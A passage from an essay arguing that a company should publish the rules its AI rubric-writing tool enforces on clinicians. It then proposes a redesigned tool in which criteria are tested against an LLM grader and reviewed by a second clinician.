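It should publish that rule. A published rule has a fixed text and someone responsible for it. A clinician can show that it gives a bad result for a patient with two illnesses, ask what evidence supports it, or request an exception. She can't do this when a hidden check backs up a suggestion. If she complains, the company can reply that she was free to ignore the advice, and she can't show that her criterion failed because she ignored it. SCHUFA gave a similar answer to the woman who was refused a loan.

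An open rule also limits what the company can demand. If the rule covers only yes-or-no wording, the clinician knows the choice of drugs is hers.

The main objection to rules is that they are rigid and spread one designer's mistakes to everyone. The instructions in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* call for three to six criteria per question. Shah's clinicians, who had a different task, wrote from one to fifteen. A limit of six would have forced some of them to merge or drop concerns, whereas an adviser could have allowed more for a complicated case. Rules can also outlive their purpose, as the German writing rules did when machine translation improved. Publishing a rule also makes it easier to game, which matters most where people compete for places, as in hiring.

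These are good reasons to have few rules, but weaker reasons to hide a rule that the system already enforces, because a hidden check spreads its designer's mistakes just as widely and makes them harder to spot. Secrecy may sometimes be justified when people could game the rule. Otherwise the company should publish the rule, limit it to what the grader demonstrably needs, allow exceptions, and set a date on which it lapses unless a new test supports it. Publishing the rule will achieve little unless someone with the power to change it hears objections.

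Helming and Marsh make a similar distinction for officials who use chatbots. They argue that an organisation can require a responsible person, specific checks, and a record of how the user tested the chatbot's influence, but cannot require one technique, such as a particular way of writing prompts, because the risks depend on the context.

### The rubric tool, redesigned

The company could rebuild its tool around these measures:

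1. The clinician writes, "The answer takes his kidneys into account", before the tool comments. The software stores her sentence and never overwrites it.
2. A short public rule says that a grader must be able to answer each criterion with yes or no. The rule sets no limit on the number of criteria.
3. The tool points out that two graders might disagree about whether a passing mention of kidney disease is enough. It proposes no drug and no replacement sentence.
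4. "Keep" and "revise" take one click each. The people who set her pay see neither count.
5. The company runs her original wording through the grader on answers that clinicians have already marked, including one that recommends naproxen. If the grader passes that answer, the company tries to improve the grader before asking her for different wording.
6. If the grader still fails, a second clinician reads the criterion. He can approve it for marking by hand, and the company pays its author as usual.
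7. The developers judge the tool by how well the finished rubrics separate safe answers from dangerous ones. Clinicians who have never used the tool decide which answers are safe.
8. Some of those clinicians keep writing rubrics without help, as a reference set.

The test in step 5 would reveal a criterion that lets naproxen through, but only because somebody thought to include an answer that recommends it. If none of the clinicians thinks of a danger, a tool that comments only on form will not mention it. The company could offer a list of commonly forgotten risks after the clinician has finished, but that would bring back advice about substance, and clinicians might come to rely on the list.

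The yes-or-no rule also puts pressure on clinicians. A clinician may sense that an answer would frighten an elderly patient but be unable to say what a grader should look for. She can ask for an exception, but if each one takes a week, she will probably learn to leave such concerns out.

Most of the redesign also costs the company money. Marking by hand is slow, and each criterion sent to a second clinician gives managers a reason to narrow the exceptions. The reference set is an obvious target for cuts, because the damage from losing it would take a long time to show.

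The clinicians may not welcome the redesign either, because a tool that supplies a finished sentence is more convenient than one that only finds a problem. The British writers also liked the AI's drafts less once the system chose less extreme ones. If the clinicians ask for the old tool back, the company will have to weigh their convenience against the safety of patients, who have no say in the choice.
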